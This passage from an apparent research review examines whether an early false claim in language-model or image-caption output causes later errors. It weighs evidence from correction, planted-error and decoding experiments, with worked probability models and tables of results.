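The relative risk of a false claim after an earlier false one is 2.5, even though no claim affected any other. A false claim is mostly a sign that the topic is obscure, so the next claim, which is about the same topic, is also more likely to be false.

This is why the sample includes only mixed answers. An answer with only false claims probably concerns a topic the model doesn't know, and an answer with only true claims one it knows well, so leaving both out makes the remaining topics more similar in difficulty, though not equal. In the invented case, the restriction removes about 35 percent of the familiar-topic answers and 3 percent of the obscure ones. The remaining answers have error rates of 0.61 and 0.35, and a relative risk of 1.73. The closeness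 to the 1.71 for Qwen3-8B is an accident of the rates chosen here, but the example shows that topic difficulty alone could produce a value of that size.

Restricting the analysis to mixed answers can also lower the ratio. A mixed answer with only two claims has one false claim, so no false claim can follow another. The ratio for mixed answers is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much one claim influences the next.

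Some clustering also arises within a single answer, because neighbouring claims tend to concern the same part of a subject, and a model may know a composer's works but not her childhood. A single invented event can also produce several false claims. If a biography says that Ilse Varga won a state prize in 1962 for her second quartet, a checker might extract the prize, the year and the work as separate claims and mark all three false. Chakrabarti's argument for causation rests mainly on an experiment that altered the model's word choices as it wrote. That experiment belongs with the evidence on timing.

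Zhao and colleagues used a stricter control for topic difficulty. They marked each fact in a GPT-4o biography as 0 if supported and 1 if not, subtracted the biography's average, and measured whether neighbouring facts deviated from that average together. Subtracting the average prevents differences in difficulty between the people described from creating a correlation. The correlation was about 0.1 between adjacent facts and statistically indistinguishable from zero at longer distances.

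That is evidence for weak, short-range clustering in a much stronger model than the Qwen3 ones. The true correlation may be stronger than the measured one, because random labelling mistakes dilute a correlation. The automatic checker disagreed with the majority of human annotators on about 11 percent of facts, while GPT-4o's error rate was only around 10 percent.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested a larger set of models in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, but their results have the same difficulty problem. They gave 16 open models 600 prompts, each asking for five facts on one topic. Accuracy fell from 51 percent on the first fact requested to 30 percent on the fifth. It was 24 percent after three errors in a row and 45 percent when the previous answer was not an error. They take this as confirmation of snowballing, but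 half of their topics come from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, which is close to the invented case above. Three errors in a row are stronger evidence of an obscure topic than one error is.

They also asked for every fact in a separate session, which gives a more useful comparison. Between 73 and 78 percent of facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both, and for every model, more facts were wrong in both than right in both. So most of the errors in the long answers also occurred when the question was asked alone, with no earlier mistake in the prefix. This suggests that these models, which have at most 12 billion parameters, make errors mainly because they lack the knowledge. Almost all of them were still slightly more accurate on the separate questions, so something about the long format does reduce accuracy.

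### What repairing one claim would prevent

Suppose the clustering is entirely causal, and an answer has ten claims, the first of which is false. Each later claim is false with probability 0.3 if the claim just before it is true, and 0.5 if that claim is false. These rates are invented but close to Qwen3-8B's in mixed answers.

Without correction, the second claim is false with probability 0.5. If a monitor repairs the first claim, that probability falls to 0.3. The repair affects the third claim only through the second, so the third claim's probability of being false falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The fourth's falls by 0.008, and so on. Over all nine later claims, the repair reduces the expected number of false claims by about 0.25, from roughly 3.5 to 3.3.

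In general, let a be the error rate after a true claim, b the rate after a false one, d = b − a, and m the number of later claims. Then

N₀ − N₁ = d + d² + … + d^m = d(1 − d^m) / (1 − d).

For a long answer this is close to d / (1 − d). The number of errors expected without repair is

N₀ = mπ + (1 − π)(N₀ − N₁), where π = a / (1 − d)

is the error rate at which the answer eventually settles. Here π is 0.375. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 raises d to 0.5 and π to 0.6, and the repair then avoids about 1.0 of 5.8 expected false claims.

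The number of false claims that one repair avoids depends on the difference between the rates of false claims after a true claim and after a false one, not on their ratio. Rates of 0.01 and 0.05 give a relative risk of 5, but one repair would avoid only about 0.04 false claims. Applied to the mixed answers in Chakrabarti's data, the formula gives 0.06 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.25 to 0.27 for the other three. Using all answers gives 0.27 for the smallest and about 0.7 for the rest, but this attributes every effect of topic difficulty to snowballing. In such a chain, the correlation between neighbouring claims equals the difference between the two rates, so the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found corresponds to about 0.11 false claims avoided per repair.

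The chain also predicts that the error rate levels off quickly. If the first claim is true, the next three are false with probabilities 0.30, 0.36 and 0.37, and the rate then stays near 0.375. Chakrabarti found that the rate rises roughly linearly through the whole answer. The influence of each claim on the next cannot produce that rise by itself, so either the model is running out of well-known facts or claims depend on more than the one just before them.

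Some evidence suggests that an error can affect more than the next few claims. When Amit and colleagues planted errors in tasks with exact answers, later errors depended more on how much of the whole prefix was correct than on the nearest items. Suppose a claim's error rate rises from 0.3 after an entirely true prefix to 0.5 after an entirely false one, in proportion to the share of false claims. Correcting the first claim then avoids about 0.7 later false claims, compared with 0.25 if only the preceding claim affected the error rate.

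The effect is larger if every later claim depends directly on the first, as several sentences in Varga's biography depend on her birthplace. With rates of 0.3 and 0.5 for all nine later claims, the repair avoids 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 false claims. The table compares these cases with one that has no causal influence, which uses the familiar and obscure topics from earlier.

| What a later claim's error rate depends on | Later false claims without correction | Avoided by repairing the first claim | True claims lost by halting |
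|---|---|---|---|
| Previous claim (0.3 or 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Previous claim (0.3 or 0.8) | 5.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Share of earlier claims that are false (0.3 to 0.5) | 3.8 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| First claim alone (0.3 or 0.5) | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Topic only (0.1 or 0.7) | 5.6 | 0 | 3.4 |

In the top row, halting avoids all 3.5 later false claims but loses 5.5 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a true claim does good.

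In the bottom row, no claim influences another, so repairing the first claim prevents no later errors. Halting looks better than in the top row, because after a false first claim the chance that the topic is obscure is 7 in 8, and an obscure topic will produce mostly false claims whatever the monitor does to the first one. Halting is worthwhile here if a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. Detecting the first error is therefore useful as a warning about the rest of the answer, even though correcting it would not make the rest more accurate.

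## Replacing the first false claim and letting the model continue

One way to hold the topic constant is to take an answer that contains an error, replace only its first false claim, and have the model regenerate the rest. Both versions then answer the same question, so an obscure subject raises the error rate in both. Chakrabarti could only approximate this control by excluding answers that were entirely true or entirely false.

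Sadi and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind on ordinary text answers. Later errors roughly halved whether the researchers inserted the correct fact or a wrong one, and the way they chose the answers could account for much of both drops.

### From 600 answers to 111

The experiment used 200 random questions from SimpleQA, whose makers wrote the questions to elicit confident errors from strong models. Each question has one short, checkable answer. GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B answered all 200 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Qwen3.6-27B writes out its reasoning before it answers.

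Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and then at least one claim that built on it. Sadi and colleagues removed 17 of these because the model hedged or refused instead of committing to a single wrong fact. That left 111 answers, of which 72 came from ALLaM, 21 from Qwen and 18 from GPT-OSS.

The researchers marked the first false claim in each answer and compared four conditions. Suppose the question is where Ilse Varga was born, and a model replies that she was born in Graz, where her father taught the organ. The original condition keeps this reply unchanged. In the correct-fact condition, the researchers cut the reply just before "Graz", insert the correct answer, "Pécs", and have the model continue as if it had written the word itself. The wrong-fact condition does the same with "Linz", a plausible wrong answer that differs from the model's own. In the isolated condition, the model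 gets the question again in a new session and has to answer in one sentence.

Two annotators independently scored all 444 texts without being told the condition. In the three longer kinds of text, they counted the claims after the point of departure that the reference contradicted or did not support. They excluded the replaced fact itself, so the scores correspond to N₀ and N₁ as defined earlier. They nearly always agreed on whether a text contained a downstream error (Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators could still tell from the reference answer which texts contained the correct fact, and some of them were authors of the paper. Any resulting bias would probably favour the correct fact over the wrong one, but the correct fact showed no such advantage.

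Before the scoring, Sadi and colleagues hypothesized that inserting the correct fact would lower the share of answers with a downstream error by at least 20 percentage points and would do better than inserting a wrong fact. They also hypothesized that wherever the repair worked, the models would give the right answer in isolation.

They list six departures from their plan. One was using SimpleQA, because their own questions had produced at most one usable error. Another was correcting their first analysis, which had overwritten one model's results whenever two models erred on the same question. That mistake left 90 answers and gave a drop of 46.7 points. The corrected analysis uses all 111 answers.

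### Half of the repaired answers still went wrong

The table compares the original answers with the versions continued after the correct fact, using the 106 answers where the model agreed to continue after it. It compares the two insertions on the 97 answers where the model continued after both.

| Condition | Answers compared | With a downstream error | False claims after the first, per answer |
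|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 106 | 92.5% | 1.70 |
| Correct fact inserted | 106 | 48.1% | 0.75 |
| Correct fact inserted | 97 | 45.4% | 0.66 |
| Different wrong fact inserted | 97 | 39.2% | 0.76 |

Replacing the first false claim with the correct fact lowered the share of answers with a downstream error by 44.3 percentage points, more than twice the planned threshold, and prevented an average of 0.95 false claims per answer. Fifty answers lost all their downstream errors and three gained one, a difference that would almost never occur by chance (p = 5.5 × 10⁻¹²). But 51 of the 106 repaired answers still contained a downstream error, so a monitor that stopped checking after the first repair would have missed a false claim in about half of them.

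In eight of the 106 original answers, the annotators found no false claim after the first, so the share in the top row is below 100 percent even though every answer had passed the screening because a later claim built on the wrong fact. Four of the eight came from GPT-OSS, which had only 18 answers in the experiment.

| Model | Complete answers | Kept for the experiment | Downstream error in the original | Downstream error after the correct fact |
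|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-2-7B | 200 | 72 | 94.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 153 | 21 | 100% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 18 | 77.8% | 44.4% |

(Qwen ran out of space while reasoning on 47 questions. The percentages leave out three ALLaM answers and two Qwen answers in which the model refused to continue.)

The error rate fell for every model, though the drop for GPT-OSS could be due to chance (p = 0.11). ALLaM supplied about two thirds of the answers, so the overall result mostly reflects that 7-billion-parameter model.

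Length does not explain why the repaired answers were better. Counted from the point of departure, the median text was 29 words long in the original condition, 28 after the correct fact and 29 after the wrong one. However, the annotators counted only false claims, so a continuation that kept its length but became vaguer would look like an improvement. The experiment also provides little evidence about errors that spread over several paragraphs, because the typical text was under 30 words.

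None of the 111 original answers included a correction of its own error. This is consistent with Yang and Jia's finding that untrained models rarely take back a wrong answer.

### A wrong replacement did as well as a true one

If later claims are false because they depend on the first false one, then replacing it with Linz should work much worse than replacing it with Pécs, since any later claim that places a school or family in Linz would also be false.

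Sadi and colleagues found no significant difference in downstream errors between inserting the correct fact and inserting a wrong one. Of the 97 answers that the model continued after both insertions, 40 had no downstream error after either insertion and 25 had at least one after both. Another 13 were free of errors only after the correct fact, and 19 only after the wrong one. In total, 54.6 percent were free of errors after the correct fact and 60.8 percent after the wrong one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). Answers had slightly fewer false claims on average after the correct fact, but this difference was also within chance.

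The 97 answers showed no clear difference between inserting the correct fact and inserting a wrong one, but they do not rule one out. A rough 95 percent interval calculated from these counts runs from 18 points in favour of the wrong fact to 5 points in favour of the correct one. Inserting a true claim rather than a false one is therefore unlikely to help much on these questions.

Refusals complicate the comparison only a little. The models refused to continue 12 times after the wrong fact and 5 times after the correct one, and Sadi and colleagues excluded those answers. Nine answers were excluded only because the model refused after the wrong fact, and in seven of those nine the continuation from the correct fact contained an error. Excluding them therefore makes the correct fact look more helpful, yet it still did no better than the wrong one. The exclusions also affect the result for Qwen,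 the one model that the correct fact seemed to help. Qwen made downstream errors in 3 of 14 answers after the correct fact and in 7 of 14 after the wrong one, but its five other answers, excluded because it refused to continue from the wrong fact, all had errors after the correct one.

In 32 of the 97 answers, the choice of inserted claim determined whether a downstream error appeared. Chance variation can explain little of this, because at temperature 0 a model nearly always continues the same text in the same way. But on these questions, a true first claim did not lead to true later claims any more reliably than a false one did.

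Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations that their design cannot separate. First, any replacement may stop the model from building on its own wrong fact. The wrong answer was the model's best guess, so the model may associate details with it that it lacks for a name somebody else picked. Second, some of the later false claims may have been independent of the first, and the new prefix happened to produce them less often.

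Inserting the correct fact still helps the reader more. The first claim in these answers is usually the answer to the question, so inserting Linz leaves that answer wrong. Counting the inserted claim, answers contain 1.76 false claims on average after a false replacement and 0.66 after a correct one.

### Selected answers improve on a second attempt

Sadi and colleagues kept only answers in which the model had already built on its first error. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to look less extreme when measured again, which is called regression to the mean. This effect would lower the error rate here even if replacing the first claim did nothing.

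Let q be the probability that a newly written continuation contains a downstream error, and suppose that q depends on the question but not on the inserted fact. Among answers kept because their original continuation had such an error, a new continuation has one with probability

E[q²] / E[q],

where E is the average over all questions. With the familiar and obscure topics from the earlier example, where q is 0.1 or 0.7, the result is again 0.625. The share of answers with a downstream error would then fall from 100 percent to 62.5 percent, though no claim had influenced any other. If q were 0.45 for every question, the share would fall to 45 percent, close to what the experiment found after either insertion.

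The screening rates roughly indicate how much of the drop regression to the mean could explain. ALLaM built on a wrong fact in 72 of its 200 answers, or 36 percent, and after the repair 51 percent of its selected answers contained a downstream error, so most of its improvement could be regression. Qwen and GPT-OSS built on a wrong fact in only 14 and 9 percent of their answers, but 42 and 44 percent of their selected answers still had errors after the repair. These two models seem to have kept failing on questions that were especially hard for them. The comparison is loose because the screening counted only claims that built on the first error, while the annotators counted any false claim, and because the screening rates include answers that were right.

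The missing control would leave the false claim, "Graz", in place, have the model write the rest again, and count the errors. At temperature 0 the model would mostly repeat itself, so the test needs either several continuations at a higher temperature or the same false claim in different words. If about 90 percent of these continuations contained a downstream error, then "Graz" was causing the errors and replacing it helped. If about 45 percent did, replacing it achieved no more than a second attempt would have.

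Work on reasoning suggests that wrong text often changes on a second attempt. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that cuts off a model's reasoning partway through and has the model finish it again from that point. The new answer is more likely to match the old one if the old one was right. If factual answers behave the same way, regenerating the text would remove some downstream errors even if the first false claim were not replaced.

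Selection can also bias a result in the opposite direction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* planted errors only in reasoning that had reached the right answer, so even a second attempt without a planted error could look worse than the original.

Selection also affects how much a monitor would help in practice. The repair prevented about 100 false claims in 106 answers, but only those 106 of the 600 answers collected qualified. Averaged over all 600, the repair prevented about 0.17 false claims per answer, before any allowance for regression. The average would be lower for GPT-OSS, the largest model, because only 18 of its 200 answers qualified.

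### What the isolated question tested

When the models were asked the question alone, they answered 2 of 111 items correctly, and both correct answers came from ALLaM. Of the 50 items where the correct fact had removed the downstream errors, they answered one correctly. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the models did not know the facts, so the later errors cannot have come from suppressed knowledge of the right answer.

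That conclusion holds for the first claim, but the low score was nearly certain. The isolated question asks for the same fact as the original question, and the researchers had kept only answers that got this fact wrong. They had to reword the question because the original wording would have reproduced the original answer at temperature 0.

The experiment also did not test the later claims separately, so it is unclear how many of them the models could have rejected. Zhang and colleagues asked their models about the claims that supported the wrong answer, and the models rejected most of them. The equivalent for Varga would be to ask whether her father taught the organ in Graz. A model that gets her birthplace wrong may still answer correctly that her father was a farmer.

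The correct replacements came from SimpleQA's answer key. A monitor without such a source would have to ask the model, which would nearly always supply another wrong fact because it doesn't know the right one. The results of the wrong-fact condition suggest that this kind of replacement might reduce the errors that follow, but it would not give the user the right answer.

If the monitor can look up the answer, stopping the model right after the corrected fact is attractive on questions like these. The user already has the one fact they asked for, and anything the model adds has nearly an even chance of containing a false claim.

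Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on questions that each model answers correctly in isolation. On those questions, a model could err because it is committed to an earlier false claim, and a repaired model could use its own knowledge. Such questions are harder to collect, because a model that knows the answer seldom gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues got around this by using questions that are hard to answer in the first word. No published experiment appears to have replaced the first false claim in ordinary text answers to questions that the model gets right in isolation.

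### A false first sentence about people the model knows

The closest substitute is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that did the reverse, adding an error to mostly accurate text. GPT-4o wrote biographies that were about 90 percent accurate on average, and the researchers made the first sentence of each false. For Harrison Ford, they changed the date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The model then wrote the rest of each biography twice, once from the original sentence and once from the false one.

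| First sentence | Precision of the first sentence | Precision of the second sentence | Precision of everything after the first | Facts after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% | 60.4 |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% | 58.6 |

The false opening sentence lowered the precision of the next sentence by half a point but left the rest of the biography slightly more accurate. About 5.2 false facts followed the false opening, compared with 5.6 after the original opening, so perfectly correcting the first sentence would not have reduced the number of false facts after it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the planted error changed the structure of the answer, because the model left out some details.

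This experiment avoids the selection problem, because the researchers did not choose biographies for their errors, and it follows the text well beyond 29 words. Its weakness is the kind of error they planted, since few facts in an actor's biography depend on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. Precision in the first sentence fell by only 14 points, which suggests that most of its facts stayed true. A false birthplace or profession would have given the model more to elaborate on.

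This result agrees with that of Sadi and colleagues where the two experiments are most alike, although it seems to conflict with the halving they found. Both experiments compared a true first claim with a false one that the researchers had supplied, and neither found a detectable difference in what followed. The large effect appears only in the comparison with the model's own original answers, where selection affects the result.

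### A planted line, and the model asked to repeat it

A model can repeat a falsehood in its prefix even when it knows the truth. In a separate study in the same paper, Sadi and colleagues put a false statement into a short text and then asked about that fact. They compared Pythia models, which use attention to look back at every earlier token, with Mamba models of similar size and training data, which carry forward a running summary of the text. With texts of 31 lines, Pythia models of 410 million parameters or more repeated the planted falsehood at least 94.6 percent of the time, while Mamba models of 370 million parameters or more did so between 29.4 and 76.3 percent of the time. The gap remained on facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the text, and a control showed that the Mamba models could read the planted line. All of these models have at most 3 billion parameters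 and were not trained as assistants. The two families also differ in more than attention, so the gap can't be attributed to attention alone.

Together with the biography results, this suggests that the effect of a false claim depends on what the model writes next. Answering the question in the Pythia and Mamba study required the fact that the planted line had falsified, and the attention models nearly always used the false version. Most sentences in a biography of Harrison Ford don't depend on his date of birth. Correcting a false claim should therefore prevent the most errors when later claims reuse the corrected fact, such as a second mention of the birthplace.

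### A control from the unchanged prefix

Amit and colleagues included the control that the SimpleQA experiment lacks, though on a task that involves no facts about the world. A model receives a long DNA sequence and has to write its complement, swapping A with T and C with G. The prompt gives examples of the rule, and each letter of the answer depends only on the corresponding letter of the input. Even so, models got 37.8 percent of the letters right on average.

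The researchers chose a position in a model's answer and edited the letters before it, correcting wrong ones or corrupting right ones. They then had the model rewrite the letter at that position. The model also rewrote it from the unedited prefix, and they subtracted that result from the results from the edited prefixes to remove any improvement that a second attempt alone would produce.

Correcting the prefix made the model more accurate on the next letter, and corrupting it made the model less accurate. Editing the whole prefix had about twice the effect of editing only the last ten letters. A knowledge gap does not easily explain this, because the model has the rule, and neither does logical consequence, because no letter follows from another. This is clean evidence that errors in a prefix can cause further errors.

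Even among answers whose prefixes were equally correct, the probability of a correct letter fell by about 0.43 as the answer grew, with 95 percent of the fall in roughly the first 67 letters. Correcting earlier errors would not remove this part of the decline. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so this is an adjusted association, whereas the effect of the edits is causal.

The finding may not apply directly to biographies. The edits changed letters throughout the prefix, while early correction changes one claim. Amit and colleagues caution that their errors fell at random positions, unlike the errors a model makes by itself. A wrong letter in a DNA sequence also supports no later claim, so the model cannot generate text that justifies it or elaborates on it.

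Corrupting a prefix hurt more than correcting it helped. If that holds for factual text, experiments that plant an error will overstate the benefit of a monitor that removes one. Even the false first sentences that Zhao and colleagues planted did no measurable harm.

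## Repairing a sentence in an image description

Unlike the DNA letters in the experiment by Amit and colleagues, descriptions of photographs contain claims about the world, and a program can check them. The program can score each sentence by comparing the objects mentioned in it with a short list of the objects in the photograph. Many studies use COCO, a public collection of photographs with labels for 80 categories of object, such as backpacks, knives and cell phones. The usual score, CHAIR, is either the share of object mentions that refer to something absent from the picture or the share of captions with at least one such mention.

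This test works the same way on every sentence of a caption, but it checks only objects. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang et al., 2025) reprints a caption by LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that takes images and text. The caption describes a man with a suitcase in an empty train station, then adds a handbag and suggests that he might have company because of it. If the photograph shows no handbag, the companion is a downstream error too, but CHAIR would count only the handbag.

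COCO's labels also miss some objects that are in the pictures, so the program marks some true mentions as false. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted a further 10 or 20 percent of the labels behind a multiple-choice test, and the methods they were comparing still ranked in the same order. Missing labels therefore probably distort the error rates more than the comparisons between methods.

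### Replacing the second or the third sentence

Peng and colleagues analysed captions of 300 COCO photographs. Hallucinated objects became more common and real ones rarer as the captions went on. Snowballing could explain this, but so could the model naming the obvious objects first and then guessing.

To separate the two, they intervened in a single sentence. For the second sentence, the model wrote five candidates, each ending at the first full stop. A parser extracted the objects mentioned in each candidate, and Grounding DINO, a program that looks for named objects in an image, checked whether they were there. The procedure kept a candidate without hallucinated objects, and the model continued from it without further checks. Later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than those in ordinary captions. Intervening only at the third sentence had a similar effect.

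The experiment scores only the text after the repair, as a test of early correction should. Peng and colleagues also seem to have applied the procedure to all the captions, which would avoid the selection problem in the SimpleQA experiment by Sadi and colleagues. But they plotted the results as curves and gave no number for either drop, so it is unclear how large the effect is or whether repairing the second sentence helps more than repairing the third.

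The experiment also lacks a control for the replacement itself. The ordinary captions always used the model's most probable words, while the repaired ones contained a sampled sentence chosen from five. A clean sentence may also be vaguer or plainer than the one it replaces. Continuing from a random choice among the five candidates would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the false object.

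### How a prefix without false objects can change later errors

Chen and colleagues showed that the style of a prefix matters even when the prefix names no new objects. They took 120 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B with no hallucinated object in the first sentence, and after that sentence added either bland filler or a passage describing the scene as bright, colourful and richly detailed. The model continued from each version, and they cut the two continuations to the same length.

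After the descriptive passage, 38 of the 120 continuations contained a hallucinated object, compared with 24 after the bland one. But the model also mentioned more objects after the descriptive passage (195 instead of 135), and the share that were hallucinated hardly changed (24.1 and 23.7 percent). A repair that makes a caption plainer could therefore reduce later errors just by making the model mention fewer objects. This is less likely to explain Peng and colleagues' result, because their repaired captions went on to include more real objects.

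In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether text from methods designed to reduce hallucination makes a better starting point. All four methods use contrastive decoding, which runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with an input altered to encourage hallucination, and favours words that score better in the normal run than in the altered one. VCD adds noise to the image, ICD adds a confusing instruction, and SID and AvisC keep only selected parts of the image. The researchers generated a prefix with each method and the continuation with ordinary decoding. The table also gives the share of full captions with a hallucinated object on AMBER, another image-description test.

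| Prefix written by | Full captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucination rate of the ordinary continuation | Change in the rate when the method itself continues, compared with an ordinary prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 46.4% | 21.26% | – |
| VCD | 46.4% | 22.51% | +0.85 points |
| ICD | 40.2% | 22.45% | +0.61 points |
| SID | 39.0% | 22.50% | +0.19 points |
| AvisC | 48.0% | 23.28% | +1.44 points |

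All four prefixes raised the hallucination rate of the text that followed, including those from SID and ICD, which made fewer errors over whole captions. Those two methods therefore seem to reduce errors through the words selected during generation, not by giving later sentences a better start.

The increases are small, and Chen and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, the number of captions behind the increases, or how many hallucinated objects the prefixes contained. Full captions from all four methods included slightly more of the real objects than those from ordinary decoding, so the prefixes may have left fewer easy objects to add in the continuation. The result shows that a method's success on whole captions is poor evidence that its text prevents later errors. It doesn't contradict the single-sentence experiment, in which the replacement had to pass a check for false objects.

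### Checking every sentence, then training on the results

When Peng and colleagues applied their procedure to every sentence, the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7 to 33.5 percent on Object HalBench, a test that asks for detailed image descriptions. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 27.9 to 17.6 percent. Woodpecker, which corrects a finished caption, left 39.6 percent of answers with a hallucinated object. That comparison favours correction during writing, but the two systems differ in more than timing. The figures also don't separate the errors the procedure prevented from those it rejected when checking each new sentence.

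Writing several candidates for each sentence slowed the model down, so Peng and colleagues used the same idea in training instead. Their system, SENTINEL, samples several versions of the next sentence and checks the objects in each with two detectors. It treats an object as hallucinated if both detectors fail to find it and ignores objects that only one finds. It then pairs a clean sentence with a hallucinated one, adds the clean sentence to the caption, and repeats this for the next sentence.

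The training is a form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one text to another. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x, c) / π₀(y⁺ | x, c) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, c) / π₀(y⁻ | x, c) ) ] ),

where x is the image and the request, c is the caption so far, y⁺ is the clean sentence and y⁻ the hallucinated one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the clean sentence becomes more probable than it was in the original model and the hallucinated one less so. Because both sentences follow the same caption c, the training targets the point where they diverge.

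After one pass over 8,600 pairs, 4.3 percent of the model's answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object. Scores on general image questions held steady or improved. The gain was smaller on AMBER, where the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 35.5 to 14.6 percent. Newer models started with lower error rates and also improved. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, went from 15.0 to 4.7 percent on Object HalBench.

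Several variants show which part of the training data mattered.

| Training data for LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs following clean sentences | 4.3% |
| Sentence pairs from the first hallucination only | 5.3% |
| Sentence pairs following the model's ordinary text | 8.6% |
| Pairs of whole captions | 10.1% |
| Sentence pairs following hallucinated sentences | 14.3% |

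Training pairs taken only from the first hallucinated sentence produced nearly all of the improvement, and pairs that followed earlier errors worked least well. Peng and colleagues conclude that intervening at the first hallucination is critical. The comparison supports this as advice about training data, but it doesn't show that repairing an error prevents later ones. The trained model makes fewer errors in the first place, and nobody measured what it writes after an error it still makes.

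A model can also lower its error rate by naming fewer objects. Peng and colleagues left out AMBER's measure of how many real objects a caption mentions, but GPT-4o-mini rated the model's descriptions slightly more detailed after training than before (8.32 against 8.21 out of 10).

### Correcting only at selected steps

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, tested whether it matters when contrastive decoding is applied, since the method normally adjusts every word and can spoil correct text. They trained a small detector on captions of 5,000 images to recognize the stretch of text that leads up to a hallucinated object. The detector uses the model's attention, meaning how strongly each step draws on the image, the prompt and the text so far. The system turns contrastive decoding on when the estimated risk of hallucination rises and off when it falls.

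The detector turned correction on at about 70 percent of steps, so Hu and colleagues compared it with correcting at a random 70 percent of steps and with correcting at seven steps in every ten. They averaged the results over five contrastive methods on 100 COCO images.

| When correction applies | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Captions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
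|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.45% | 37.02% | 38.77% |
| Every step | 13.11% | 36.44% | 40.68% |
| Random 70% of steps | 14.60% | 36.85% | 40.80% |
| Seven steps in every ten | 14.67% | 36.48% | 41.03% |
| Steps chosen by the detector | 12.29% | 32.40% | 44.81% |

Correcting less often helped only when the corrections were made at the chosen steps. The improvement was about four captions in 100, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. Results on AMBER were mixed. With VCD, the detector reduced the share of InternVL3.5-8B captions with a hallucinated object from 38.67 to 28.00 percent. With another method, Self-Aug, it raised the share for Qwen3VL-8B from 35.33 to 38.33 percent.

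The detector may also owe some of its success to recognizing late text rather than signs of a coming error. Hu and colleagues dropped from the training data every real object that appeared after the first hallucinated one, because the text might already have gone off course by then. That choice assumes a form of snowballing, and it leaves real objects concentrated near the beginning of captions. Neither random nor regular correction controls for this difference in position.

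The same problem affects one of their findings about attention, that the models paid less attention to their own earlier text just before a hallucinated object. The measure is an average over all the words written so far, so it tends to fall as a caption grows, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. The finding may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the earlier text leads to hallucinations.

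HALMES adjusts word probabilities before an object is named, so when it works, no false claim enters the prefix. It is evidence that choosing where to intervene can help, but it does not test whether repairing one claim improves the rest of the description.

### Errors the model can check against its input

In all these experiments, the picture stays in the model's input while it writes. If LLaVA invents a handbag, the evidence against it is available at every later step, and removing the false sentence lets the model describe what the picture shows. When a model invents Ilse Varga's birthplace, nothing in the question contradicts it, and the model can draw only on what it learned in training.

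LLaVA often seems able to tell when an object is absent from a picture. When Chen and colleagues asked it directly about absent objects, it wrongly answered yes only 8.11 percent of the time, though it hallucinated more than a fifth of the objects it named in the captions described above. These questions resemble an isolated check, except that they did not ask about the particular objects it had invented. LLaVA also missed about a quarter of the objects that were present, so its low error rate on absent objects is partly due to a tendency to answer no.

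The repair used by Peng and colleagues works only if the model can produce a correct sentence itself, because the clean sentence comes from the model's own five candidates. If the fact is obscure, all five are likely to be wrong. On the obscure questions that Sadi and colleagues used, even inserting the true fact worked no better than inserting a false one. Repairing a single sentence in a caption is therefore weak evidence that the same repair would help in a biography of someone the model knows little about.

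The results should carry over better to text tasks that supply their own evidence, such as summarizing a contract or answering from a retrieved article, because there too the model can check its claims against its input. None of these three studies tested such tasks, and a summary can go wrong in many more ways than a list of objects. A monitor would need a text checker that works as well as the object detectors, and even those were unreliable alone. In one comparison by Peng and colleagues, models trained on sentences checked by a single detector hallucinated objects in 12.3 to 19.3 percent of answers, depending on the detector, compared with 6.6 percent when two detectors had to agree.

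## How soon an intervention must come

The caption experiments compared repairs made one sentence apart, so they cannot show whether the chance to prevent later errors disappears within a few words of the first error. Other researchers have intervened at single tokens, but they changed the model's internal state or its word probabilities rather than the text. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to a monitor that rewrites a false claim.

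### Forcing the first token of the right answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested the earliest possible moment, when the model picks the first token of its answer. They put 500 short factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the first token of the right answer was not the model's top-ranked choice on 358 to 426 of the questions.

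On these failures they edited the model's final internal state, just before the model converts it into word probabilities. Let h be that state and u a direction of length 1 that raises the score of the right token. The edited state is

h′ = h + (T − h·u) u,

where h·u measures how strongly the state supports the right token and T is the median of that support on questions the same model answered correctly. The edit gives the right token as much support as it has in a typical successful answer.

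The model then began with the right token in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of the failures, but only 30.5 to 38.0 percent of the full answers were correct. One likely reason is that a first token is often only part of a name. For example, "San" could begin San José, the right answer, or San Diego. Also lowering the wrong token's score produced the right first token more often, but did not consistently improve the full answers.

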